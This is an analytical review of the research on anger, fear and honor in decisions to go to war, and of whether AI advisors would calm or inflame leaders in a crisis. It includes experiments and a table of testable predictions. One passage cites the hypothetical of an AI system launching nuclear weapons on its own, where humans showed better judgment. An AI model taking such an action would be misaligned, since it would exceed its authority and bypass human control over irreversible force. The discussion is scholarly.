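The news reached Paris on July 14, and crowds called for war. French ministers ordered mobilization, then considered appealing to a congress of European powers but dropped the idea that night. The legislature voted money for the war the next day, and on July 19 France declared the war, in which nearly 200,000 people died.

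Hall defines a provocation as an act that leaders see as a deliberate and wrongful challenge to their values or goals, and that sets off outrage and a rash, aggressive response. He distinguishes personal outrage, which leaders feel, from popular outrage, which the public feels, and performative outrage, which leaders display. He adds that these can feed one another and that people with ulterior motives can amplify them. The events of July 1870 fit this account. Bismarck had amplified the insult before Gramont or the crowds read it. Gramont was offended, the crowds were furious, and a minister who looked calm in front of them would have seemed weak.

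The abandoned congress would have let France drop its demand at Europe's request instead of in response to William's refusal, and saving face in this way lowers h. The ministers thought of the congress themselves, then talked themselves out of it within hours. An advisor that kept reminding them of this option through the evening might have helped more than one that gave them new information.

Better information was available. Benedetti's own reports described a refusal but no insult, and software comparing them with the published text could have flagged the difference in seconds. That might have calmed a minister whose anger was personal. It would have done much less to calm the crowd, which had read only Bismarck's version.

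It is also not certain that outrage caused the war. Outrage explains the war's timing better than it explains the underlying rivalry. French leaders had strategic reasons to resist a Prussian prince on their southern border, and they believed their army was ready. Historians also disagree about how far Bismarck planned the crisis. *The Franco-Prussian Conflict of 1870* (Becker, 2008) responds to criticism from the historian David Wetzel and defends the idea that Bismarck sought a "provoked defensive war". If Becker is right, a calmer French cabinet might have faced another provocation before long.

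### When leaders have the choice but not the control

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case of this problem, because a single person may be able to order their use. No sane leader would knowingly start a war that destroys both sides, so it is hard to see how one nuclear power can frighten another. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance." He compared the two sides to climbers roped together on a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can dance near the edge, where a slip would kill them both, until the one who can tolerate less risk gives in.

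Pauly and McDermott think this account leaves out the people who make the decisions. An accident may kill a pilot or destroy a city, but someone must still decide to respond with a nuclear launch. A rational leader would choose not to, but leaders are not reliably rational, so the danger remains. It can come from accidents that start a chain of events, from subordinates or enemies who act on their own, or from leaders who fail to control themselves. In each case, the outcome depends partly on how a frightened or furious person responds.

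Pauly and McDermott expect strong emotion to work more like a tipping point, with little change for some time and then a sudden jump. This is another reason to doubt that escalation works like a ladder. An AI advisor that estimates danger from the last few steps would do badly in such a crisis, because the worst decision could come right after a week of restraint.

Their historical examples are suggestive. During the 1973 Middle East war, the American secretary of state warned that the United States would not accept Soviet troops in the conflict. The Soviet ambassador replied that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops." In 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbor, and President McKinley later reflected that he might have kept the peace with Spain if public opinion had not been inflamed and he had still been able to restrain Congress. McKinley's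 case resembles that of the French ministers, because calming the president would not have calmed Congress.

But examples like these can't establish how often emotion controls leaders' decisions. The Soviet ambassador had good reason to make his government sound angry, whether or not it was, and the two superpowers did not go to war. No leader has started a nuclear war out of anger, so the theory's most important claim has no direct test. The examples do show that governments take each other's anger seriously enough for it to work as a threat.

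It is difficult to coerce an opponent by appearing out of control. Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think that he might do anything, and in 1969 he sent nuclear-armed bombers toward Soviet airspace to support that impression. Hanoi saw that he was pretending. A North Vietnamese official later explained that the tactic failed because American troops were leaving, which weakened the threat.

Pauly and McDermott also distinguish a leader who cannot control an impulse from one who is in full control but wrong about what the enemy is doing, as after a false alarm. Accurate analysis can correct the mistake about the enemy, but it may not help a leader who already knows the facts and wants to strike anyway. That leader may need delay or another person in the room. McDermott (2026) warns that new weapons, including uses of AI, raise the risk of misperception and add time pressure. If outrage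 fades with time, a system that shortens the wait before a decision could do harm even when its analysis is correct.

### Is honor an investment?

A skeptic could accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that emotion has much to do with it. States that let insults pass may invite more of them. If a retaliatory strike would do a state 0.1 units of harm but prevent a future challenge that would do 0.2, a calm leader should order it. On this view, talk of honor is a traditional way of describing sensible efforts to maintain a reputation.

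Some patterns in the record support the view that states and leaders defend their reputations out of calculation rather than blind rage, because they are more willing to resist or fight when a reputation has more future value. Dafoe and colleagues describe a study by Todd Sechser, which found that states are more likely to resist threats from challengers they expect to meet again, such as those nearby, powerful or known for aggression. Barbara Walter found that governments facing many potential separatist groups have more reason to resist the first one. Dafoe found evidence that leaders fight more as if they are building a reputation early in their time in office, when they have the most years left to benefit from it.

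Fighting to build a reputation may not work, however. Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press each searched the records of past crises and found little evidence that governments judged a rival's threats by its earlier behavior. If observers ignore earlier behavior, a leader who fights to impress them is wasting lives. Dafoe and colleagues urge caution about that conclusion. Officials rarely write down what their colleagues already know, such as a rival's reputation. Leaders whose reputations would suffer most from backing down also tend not to back down, so the record contains few of the cases in which the damage would have been greatest.

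More fundamentally, Dafoe and colleagues call the debate over whether leaders value status for itself or for its uses "largely futile," because both explanations can be true of the same act. The most effective threats are automatic. A country known for avenging its dead whatever the consequences may rarely need to, and a culture of honor or a leader's hot temper can make such a threat believable in a way that cold calculation can't. The strike may be senseless when the time comes, even though the disposition to strike has benefited the country over the preceding decades.

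That may be right as an explanation of past wars, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to install an advisor. If the president's anger is only an error, an advisor that calms it only helps. But if fear of that anger has restrained the neighbor for years, the same advisor could prevent a strike tonight and make another sinking more likely later, at least once the neighbor learns about the advisor.

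In the roundtable by Levy and colleagues, O'Neill argues that a status explanation has to do better than one based on power. His example is the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. Neither changed the strategic balance, since Russia and the United States could each already destroy the other after a first strike, so he thinks their appeal was probably prestige. He also argues that status includes a norm, because members of the group believe they ought to defer to those above them. A reputation for resolve involves no such belief. This norm helps explain why a slight feels like a wrong and not merely a loss.

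In a crisis, status is seldom easy to separate from other motives. On July 24, 1914, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told his colleagues that if Russia abandoned Serbia, it would become a second-rank power and its prestige in the Balkans would collapse. Renshon reads this as evidence that Russian leaders saw the conflict as mostly about status. Jack Levy and William Mulligan see the crisis as a matter of reputation for resolve and the balance of power. As they point out, when Sazonov reported to the tsar on July 25, he dwelt on the need to prevent Austrian dominance and barely mentioned honor. He may have held both concerns, or he may have chosen his words for each audience.

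More documents would help only slightly, and larger datasets are limited because humiliations do not occur at random. France lost its pride, two provinces and its position in Europe together in the defeat of 1871, so nobody can observe what it would have done in Africa if it had lost only one of them.

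## Experiments on anger, fear and insult

Experimenters can study an insult apart from the losses that usually come with it. They can use only mild insults, though, and much of this research relies on a game in which players divide a few dollars.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. Responders typically refuse offers of less than a fifth of the total. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. A responder who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up $1 to deprive the proposer of $9. Refusal resembles war in the bargaining model because both sides lose by it.

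Anger seems to drive many of these refusals. *Self regulation in ultimatum bargaining* (Kirk et al., 2011) cites a 1996 study by Pillutla and Murnighan in which responders often reacted angrily to the offer before refusing it. The paper also describes a version of the game in which the proposer keeps the money whatever the responder does. In that version, responders accepted unfair offers nearly every time, which suggests that they refuse in order to punish the proposer.

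These results bear on the argument that people defend their honor to build a reputation that helps them later. A responder who plays once against a stranger gains nothing later by looking tough, so deterrence cannot be the reason for refusing, unless people bring habits into the laboratory that help them elsewhere.

The anger can also fade or find another outlet. Xiao and Houser found in 2005 that responders refused unfair offers less often when they could tell the proposer how they felt. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Grimm and Mengel made responders wait about ten minutes before deciding, and acceptance of low offers rose from under 20 percent to 60–80 percent. An advisor could easily apply both findings, by drafting a furious protest for the president or by persuading her to wait.

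The protest's audience matters, however. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, studied China with two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment. They argue that leaders who publicly invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A president who vents on television may feel better but find it harder to hold back, while a private message to the neighbor carries less of that risk.

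### Anger and fear push in opposite directions

Anger and fear are both unpleasant responses to an attack, but they change judgments of risk in opposite ways. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that angry people made optimistic estimates of what would happen to them and preferred riskier options, while frightened people made pessimistic estimates and preferred safer options. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that angry people feel sure about what happened and in control of what comes next, while frightened people feel neither sure nor in control.

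Lerner and three colleagues tested how fear and anger affected 973 Americans' perceptions of risk after the attacks of September 11, 2001 (*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003). Fear raised people's estimates of the danger and their plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both.

If anger affects a president's view of the neighboring country as it affected these people's views of their own futures, she will underestimate that country's resolve and demand too much. Fear should make her overestimate its resolve and demand too little, which is a safer error.

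Bargaining experiments partly support this. *Can Nervous Nelly Negotiate?* reports four studies that compared anxious negotiators with people in a neutral mood. Anxious negotiators expected worse results, made lower first offers, responded faster, left earlier and earned less. Lower demands should make a settlement easier. Leaving early is harder to interpret, because a government that walks out of crisis talks may start the war it fears, whereas a participant in a laboratory loses only a little money.

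### A dead pilot over the East China Sea

*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) reports the most direct experiment on provocation. In February 2016, the researchers recruited 1,761 Americans online and had them read about a tense dispute between the United States and China over military access to the East China Sea. One group read only this background. The others also read about one of four incidents: a Chinese attack that killed an American pilot, a fatal collision after a Chinese plane made several close passes, a near miss after similar passes, or a fatal crash in a storm during a routine flight. Everyone then answered questions about how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

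| Incident | Would use force | Would accept some economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% |
| Attack, pilot killed | 64% | 66% |
| Close passes, near miss | 46% | 58% |
| Close passes, collision, pilot killed | 58% | 66% |

The pilot's death in the storm had no measurable effect on any answer. A pilot's death hardened people's positions only when someone had caused it while trying to coerce the United States.

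Even a calm observer would learn something about China from a deliberate attack, so part of the rise from 40 to 64 percent could be sensible. The near miss and the collision make a better comparison, because the Chinese pilot takes the same risks in both stories and only luck differs. Respondents judged China's military strength and intentions to be about the same in both, yet support for force was 12 points higher after the collision. The comparison is imperfect because people who read about the collision expected more American deaths to follow. They were only slightly more willing to accept military deaths or a risk of war, and those differences could be due to chance.

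Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang also asked respondents which considerations mattered to them. Avoiding a costly conflict mattered most overall, but respondents who read about the attack or the collision gave more weight to punishing China and honoring the dead pilot, and less to the risk of war. Those who read about the attack gave less weight to that risk even though they expected about ten more American deaths than those who read about no incident. This looks like anger, though a calm concern for national honor could produce the same answers, since the questions were about reasons rather than feelings.

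An advisor could use this result to point out that a collision is no better evidence of the neighbor's intentions than a near miss. Quickly identifying the cause of a death would help even more if the cause was a storm.

### Losing status and looking ahead

Very few experiments on status include people who hold real power. For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Jonathan Renshon recruited 77 people from an executive program at Harvard, mostly senior government officials and military officers, and 64 Boston-area adults with similar demographics. Each participant wrote for several minutes about a work situation in which they might lose status, one in which they might gain it, or a typical day.

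They then played what Renshon calls the Island Game. Each player began with half an island and $10, held as 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each. On every turn, players could stop and cash in their remaining soldiers or send up to 15 of them to fight for more land. Capturing the whole island paid $200, but nobody did, because Renshon had programmed the game so that players lost ground in every round. The number of soldiers they used therefore measured how long they kept spending money on a fight they were losing.

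People who had written about losing status spent more on average than those who had written about a typical day, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depended on how much authority players had in their working lives. After writing about losing status, players with little authority wasted more money, and players with a lot of authority wasted less. Among those who had written about a typical day, authority made no clear difference.

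This evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, since it comes from subgroups of 141 people divided among three conditions. Still, the pattern appeared with several measures of power. The essays had nothing to do with the island, so worry about standing in one setting affected a decision in another. Renshon does not conclude that leaders are immune. A president has great authority at home but may feel weak beside a stronger neighbor, and leaders who believe their state is in decline may be especially vulnerable. The game is also better evidence about refusing to end a war than about starting one.

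*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017), by Renshon, Julia Lee and Dustin Tingley, found, more surprisingly, that emotional arousal made people less prone to commitment problems. The study tested the idea, central to Powell's theory, that a state may fight now because its rival will be stronger later. In its laboratory experiments, people bargained while the balance of power changed, and sensors measured arousal through the skin's electrical conductance. People did refuse offers when they expected the opponent to gain power. But arousal interfered with the reasoning behind such refusals, which requires working out what the opponent will demand later before deciding what to do today.

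In Powell's model, a calm leader of a declining state may attack because she foresees its decline. If she is too agitated to think that far ahead, she may accept today's offer and avoid war. An advisor that showed her the next ten years in a clear table would restore her reason to attack.

Skin conductance measures how aroused people are, but not whether they are angry or afraid. These experiments therefore cannot show which emotion interfered with thinking ahead, or whether an angry leader would react like a frightened one.

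### Offers and threats from machines

The neighbor may have its own AI assistant, so the president could be responding to something a machine helped produce. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) reports brain scans of 19 responders who believed that some offers came from people and others from a computer. They refused offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with disgust and other negative emotions, than unfair offers from a computer. Van 't Wout and colleagues (2006) similarly found that skin conductance rose in response to unfair offers from people but not from a computer.

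Responders may accept a computer's offer more readily because a computer cannot mean to insult them, but also because refusing the offer punishes nobody. Responders accept almost anything when they cannot punish. In a crisis, the government using the software can be punished, so an insulting demand might cause just as much anger if a machine drafted it as if a person did.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied how people treat someone represented by a machine. They put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but each was labeled either human or AI. When players labeled human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the opponent labeled human and 2.4 to the one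 labeled AI. In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned about 18 percent less per round. The gap was nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, although the data do not rule out that this description modestly changed the gap.

A neighboring country that believes it is bargaining with the president's software might therefore open with a less generous offer. The president would still read that offer with the sensitivity to unfairness that human responders show in the ultimatum game.

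People may also escalate less against machines. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), people competed for a prize over 30 rounds and escalated more against a rival labeled human than against one described as an AI trained to play optimally. Even so, both players finished with a profit in only 5.1 percent of pairs that included an AI agent, compared with 14.9 percent of all-human pairs. The researchers attribute that gap to their own agents, which had few examples of successful coordination to learn from. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the wider evidence on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones as mixed.

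Threats, by contrast, can be more frightening when a machine would carry them out, because it has no feelings about the consequences. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other a computer launches automatically.

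Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share strongly opposed to defying the threat from 10.9 to 20 percent. In a repeat of the experiment with about 1,060 people and milder wording, the automated threat again seemed more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

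Schwartz and Horowitz then gave both versions to 117 members of the British Parliament. The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in either case, but their support for defying Russia was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians either felt less certain of their estimates, because nobody can reason with a computer, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down.

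None of these studies shows how people react to a human leader who has only consulted AI. An automated launch system differs greatly from an advisor that leaves the decision to a president, and in the bargaining experiments the machine was the opponent or the opponent's delegate. The studies do suggest that people count on some reluctance in their opponents and become more cautious when a machine might lack it.

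### Fear as a brake

Leaders who imagine a burning city may hold back out of horror. An AI advisor that removed all emotion from their decisions would remove this restraint along with their anger.

Even an advisor that only corrects mistakes can have this effect. Suppose a full war would cost the president 1 unit, and a strike on the port carries a 25 percent chance of starting one. She strikes if the strike is worth more to her than the chance of war as she sees it. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples.)

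| President's state | Value of the strike to her | Chance of war as she sees it | Without advice | After the advisor corrects the estimate to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.20 | 25% | Holds back | Holds back |
| Angry and overconfident | 0.20 | 15% | Strikes | Holds back |
| Angry, overconfident and wants revenge | 0.30 | 15% | Strikes | Strikes |
| Wants revenge but frightened | 0.30 | 35% | Holds back | Strikes |

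The advisor is accurate in every case. It prevents a strike when anger has only distorted the president's estimate of the danger, but it makes no difference when she is also set on revenge. In the last row it causes the strike, because it removes her exaggerated fear but not her wish for revenge. A better advisor would need to identify why she was holding back before reassuring her.

Fear does not always restrain leaders, though. The anxious negotiators in the experiments had no way to attack first, but a leader who fears that a neighbor is about to launch may strike first. Accurate reassurance could then prevent a war. Calming a leader can be dangerous if she instead fears the consequences of her own strike, because that fear holds her back.

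### How well the participants stand in for leaders

Ordinary people generally seem to react to changes in a scenario much as elites do, according to Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 paired experiments, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite. The two groups can still start from different positions, especially on the use of nuclear weapons. Voters' reactions also matter because leaders have to answer to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz describe another experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favored it.

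Students are a poorer substitute for leaders when the question involves power. Kertzer and Renshon found that asking students to act as if they were leaders made them act more like themselves. Experience in office does not reliably improve judgment. The powerful players in the Island Game resisted the threat of lost status, but in experiments in Belgium, Canada and Israel, sitting politicians were more likely than other citizens to keep investing in a failing course.

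Renshon argues from earlier research that paying participants something makes a difference, but paying them more usually changes little. That eases concern about an experiment that uses $10 instead of $100, but it is weak evidence of how a president would react to the deaths of thirty-one sailors, when she will spend the night with advisers and may be held responsible for a war. The experiments are better evidence that anger and fear push decisions in different directions than of how strongly either would affect her.

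In research that Renshon reviews, people who felt powerful discounted what others told them and made less accurate judgments as a result. Students and online volunteers probably feel less powerful than a president, so experiments on them may overstate how far any advisor, human or machine, could change a president's mind.

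## Arguments for a calming and for an inflaming advisor

None of these experiments gave an angry person an AI advisor. Some scholars argue that such an advisor would calm people in a crisis and others that it would inflame them, but there is still little direct evidence for either view. Each argument implies a prediction that researchers could test.

### Seeing the other side's fear

In a 2024 article on nuclear crises, the political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued that AI could help leaders recognize when an opponent is frightened. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. Leaders show what Holmes and Wheeler call "security dilemma sensibility" when they accept that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have helped cause it. In their summary in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force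 Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), they suggest that AI could support this sensibility by finding patterns in past and current data that human analysts overlook.

Suppose the president's navy had doubled its patrols a month before the sinking. An assistant could point this out and add that the neighbor's commanders may have expected an attack. Angry people tend to feel sure about what happened, so a second plausible explanation might make the president less angry. It would also give her something to ask the neighbor.

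But fear could explain the missile without explaining the comic song. If the neighbor sank the ship deliberately and enjoyed it, an accurate account of its motives would make her angrier. So if the argument is right, advice should have a large calming effect when the opponent's motive is unclear and little or none when its contempt is obvious. If advice reduced strikes equally in both cases, the cause would probably be something simpler, such as the time people spent reading it.

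Holmes and Wheeler support their case with thought experiments on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for a real attack. Scholars looking back on these crises know far more about what each side feared than an advisor would have known at the time. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* draws a gloomier conclusion from the same two cases and a false alarm in 1983. It suggests that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might have launched nuclear weapons, while in each case a human showed better judgment.

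Brookings imagines an AI that makes the decision, while Holmes and Wheeler imagine one that only advises, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. But in either role, a model that learned about a neighboring country from a leader's own defense staff's reports may repeat the staff's view of it instead of offering another.

Holmes and Wheeler want AI to complement human judgment, partly because AI cannot experience fear or trust, as Scimex summarizes their view in *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* They also warn that relying on it heavily could depersonalize diplomacy, since leaders often build trust face to face. Researchers could test this in a wargame by comparing how often players contact the other side with and without an AI assistant.

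### Tired leaders and early warning

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of articles on AI in decisions to go to war. One contributor, Karina Vold, suggests that AI could help commanders by narrowing and ranking their options, helping them picture the situation, and offsetting emotional and physical fatigue. Wearable devices can already detect a fast heart rate or a lack of sleep, and software can look for signs of emotion in what someone types. A president who learned that she was exhausted might postpone a decision until morning, or she might stop wearing the device.

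Narrowing the options also carries a risk. If an angry request shapes the ranking, the more restrained options may be removed first. Holmes and Wheeler's proposal avoids this risk because they want leaders to consider more interpretations.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala adds that pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Leaders with that confidence have less reason to launch early. Zala still wants governments to limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for, and favors tasks such as checking compliance with arms control agreements.

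When attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 10,000 suspicious movements precede an attack, and that a system flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the harmless ones. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent raises that share to about 65 percent. Better software could help a great deal, but a leader who hears only that the system catches nine attacks in ten will overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

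Nobody can measure these rates for nuclear attacks. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense (2025) that he would expect an AI system to fail badly in a nuclear crisis, because such systems need large amounts of data and cannot adapt to novel conditions. His description is too sweeping for current models, which handle many unfamiliar problems. But he is right that there are no past nuclear wars to learn from, and for the same reason nobody can show that a system is reliable before a leader has to trust it.

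### Imagined futures that look like forecasts

In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, Johnson (2026) expects generative AI to make crises more dangerous by blurring forecasting and foresight, which planners usually keep apart. Forecasting estimates how likely an event is, while foresight imagines many possible futures, including unlikely ones, to prepare for surprise. Generative AI can produce an imagined future with a detailed story and a percentage attached, which leaders may mistake for a forecast. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight" and describes three ways it could lead to escalation.

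One way an AI advisor could inflame a crisis is by making extreme outcomes seem normal. If a model's simulations of a naval crisis near Taiwan keep ending in a Chinese nuclear response, planners may come to treat that response as a standard possibility. Johnson thinks models tend toward such outcomes because they are trained on writing about war, which focuses on escalation. Crises that leaders defused are harder to document.

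Human analysts have sometimes been too cautious. Johnson cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who blamed the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor partly on analysts' reluctance to make bold assertions. A machine that faces no penalty for being wrong might correct for that. The effect on escalation also depends on how planners' views change. If they come to think nuclear war is more likely, they may become more careful, or they may want to strike before the enemy does. If they only find the prospect less shocking, they lose a reason for restraint. A study would have to measure both beliefs about likelihood and willingness to use force.

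The second danger is that a model presents an ambiguous act as clearly hostile. After American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran attacked a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties. Johnson says that human analysts recognized this as restraint but that a generative system might have classified it simply as aggression. Researchers could check this guess by giving several models the facts available that day. They would have to disguise the countries, since newer models may have learned how the episode ended.

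Finally, predictions can change the behavior they forecast. In a fictional scenario that Johnson sets in 2028, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. American commanders raise alert levels and disperse aircraft. A Chinese system then estimates a 91 percent chance of an American strike, China mobilizes its missile brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95 percent.

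Starfire's last step can be a mistake even if its first estimate was right. Odds of 82 percent are about 4.6 to 1, and odds of 95 percent are 19 to 1. To move from one to the other, Starfire must treat the mobilization as about four times more likely if China had been planning an attack than if it had not. But the American alert might have caused China to mobilize in either case. If so, the mobilization reveals nothing about China's original plans, and on that question the estimate should stay at 82 percent. (China might still become more likely to strike because it now fears an attack, but then the remedy is to reassure it.)

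A system that took into account the effects of its own side's actions could avoid this mistake. Holmes and Wheeler hope for such an advisor, so their disagreement with Johnson is partly about what the software will be able to do. Researchers could test this by describing the same Chinese mobilization to a model with and without a preceding American alert. If the model raised its estimate of China's original hostility equally in both versions, that would support Johnson.

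Johnson also argues that generated scenarios can themselves arouse emotion. Imagining a future event can cause excitement or fear, and Johnson cites neuroscience research suggesting these reactions can make events seem to unfold faster and heighten sensitivity to threats. A president who watches an animation of a second missile hitting her main port may feel she has less time than she does.

Johnson did not measure the emotions of anyone using such a system, and wrote the fictional scenarios with help from ChatGPT to illustrate the theory rather than test it. The emotional effect may depend on what the animation shows. A leader who sees a simulation of her own capital after the neighbor retaliates could become more cautious. Johnson reasonably accepts that AI could support restraint under some conditions, but unless researchers specify those conditions in advance, the theory could explain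 any result.

### Deference and responsibility

Erskine and Miller worry more about how people treat the advice than about what it contains. Because language models imitate human expression so well, leaders may believe the models deliberate and seek the truth. They may then defer to the models more than they should, and end up merely endorsing recommendations they can't understand or check.

Because deference strengthens whatever the advisor recommends, its effect on escalation depends on what models tend to recommend.

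In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) lists immunity to groupthink among the possible advantages of AI. Groupthink is a group's tendency to settle on a view and stop questioning it. Ministers can still accept a program's answer in this way, and Yee-Kuang Heng, another contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, wants governments to train officials and change their institutions to guard against it.

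Using several AI advisors might help if their errors are independent. Erskine and Miller point out that the 18 intelligence organizations in the United States may each use their own AI systems and give the president competing assessments. They see this mainly as a problem, but disagreement might also reveal a mistake. If three systems are each wrong a fifth of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong together in only 0.8 percent of cases, but this could rise to as much as 20 percent if they share training data and make the same mistakes. Johnson warns that agreement between models may only reflect their similarity.

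A weaker sense of responsibility is more clearly connected to the use of force. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who treat a machine as an agent may let themselves "off the moral hook." A president who feels less responsible for the deaths that follow a strike has one less reason to refuse it. But she could also use the machine as an excuse for restraint. Backing down might be less humiliating if she could tell furious voters that her analysts and their software had advised her to wait.

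Records could also affect her sense of responsibility. Sarah Logan, also writing in the collection, observes that officials' records of their deliberations can help others hold leaders accountable later, and fears that AI will disrupt this. However, an AI system could record every request word for word, and the president might phrase her requests more carefully if she knew that an inquiry would later read them.

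### Does a calm tone produce a calm decision?

Renic accepts that revenge, fear and frustration have driven reckless wars, and that a system without those feelings might help leaders reject wars they cannot win. But Renic argues that leaders also need a "tragic sensibility," an awareness that they can't foresee everything and that force may achieve much less than they hope. Confident machine analysis could weaken that awareness.

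Renic gives the example of Vietnam, where American officials relied on statistics that were often irrelevant or wrong, measured progress by counting enemy dead, and underestimated North Vietnam's will to fight. In Libya in 2011, an AI advisor could have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory without warning that the country would fall apart afterward. Humans made the mistakes in both wars, so neither shows that AI would do worse, but both show that numerical, unemotional analysis can make a bad war look sensible.

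A sober paragraph about striking the port, with an estimated chance of success, could therefore leave the president calmer but more certain that she should strike.

Researchers could separate these effects by giving angry participants the same recommendation in either calm or emotional language, then measuring their anger, confidence and choices. If a calm tone works as its supporters hope, both anger and the number of strikes should fall. If it mainly makes the recommendation seem more authoritative, anger may fall while confidence rises and the number of strikes stays the same or increases. Because anger could fall in both cases, measuring it alone would not distinguish them.

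### When delay helps

In the ultimatum game, waiting made people more willing to accept unfair offers, but their opponents could not use the delay to prepare an attack, as an adversary in a crisis might. Delay helps in a crisis only if anger fades faster than the pressure to act grows.

Suppose a calm president would value a strike at −0.10 on the first night and so would hold back. Anger adds 0.20 that night, and the amount halves each day. Each day of waiting also makes a strike seem more valuable, because she fears that the neighbor will attack first. The table shows her total value for a strike when this pressure grows slowly and when it grows quickly. (The numbers are again invented.)

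| Days after the sinking | Added by anger | Total if pressure adds 0.01 a day | Total if pressure adds 0.04 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.025 | −0.045 | 0.045 |

When pressure grows slowly, a two-day delay prevents the strike. When it grows quickly, she wants to strike throughout, and by the third day she would do so even without anger.

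An advisor that provides earlier warning of an attack can reduce this pressure, because she no longer has to act just in case. An advisor whose advice takes a long time to question or explain leaves the pressure unchanged. Johnson worries about this kind of delay, which occurred in a wargame hosted by the Carnegie Endowment when players stopped to examine an AI's reasoning. The calming argument is therefore strongest when the advisor both prolongs the wait and makes it safer.

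### Conveying the cost of war

The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) argues that AI weighs risk and reward differently from humans because it has no concern for its own survival. This is a serious objection to letting AI make the decision, but a weaker one to using it as an advisor. An advisor without feelings could still horrify the person deciding, just as a written account of a bombed city can horrify a reader.

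What the advisor includes probably matters more. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, warns that language models have little open data on the aftermath of nuclear attacks. But survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left detailed accounts, so a model can describe what such weapons do to people more easily than predict how a modern nuclear war would unfold.

An advisor's effect also depends on what the user asks for. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical commander who asks a model to compare strike options by how likely each is to end the conflict or provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Such a comparison could steer the commander away from the most dangerous strike. But if it covers only strikes, it leaves out the option of holding back, and a probability of nuclear war gives little sense of what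 the war would be like. Researchers could test whether fewer people choose to strike when the comparison also describes the likely casualties on both sides.

### The possibility of no effect

Some writers doubt that AI advice will matter much in the gravest decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political and military decisions, and that AI will never have the role it plays in studies and films. CSIS doubts that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals will change how risky they think escalation is, but that leaves open how an AI advisor might affect an individual leader's judgment.

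Erskine and Miller note that AI already contributes to the intelligence that governments use, so a president who refuses to consult an AI could still be influenced by one. For example, her generals might bring her a list of options that software had helped rank. A fair test of the skeptics' view would have to vary the tools her staff use as well as the advice she reads herself.

The table lists predictions for angry leaders, and each test would also need a calm group for comparison.

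| Mechanism | Predicted direction | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the adversary's fear | Calming, mainly when its motive is unclear | Compare advice that includes this explanation with equally long advice that does not |
| Earlier and more reliable warning | Calming | Vary warning time and false alarm rates in a wargame |
| Repeated extreme scenarios | Inflaming | Vary how many scenarios end in nuclear war, then measure expected likelihood and willingness to use force |
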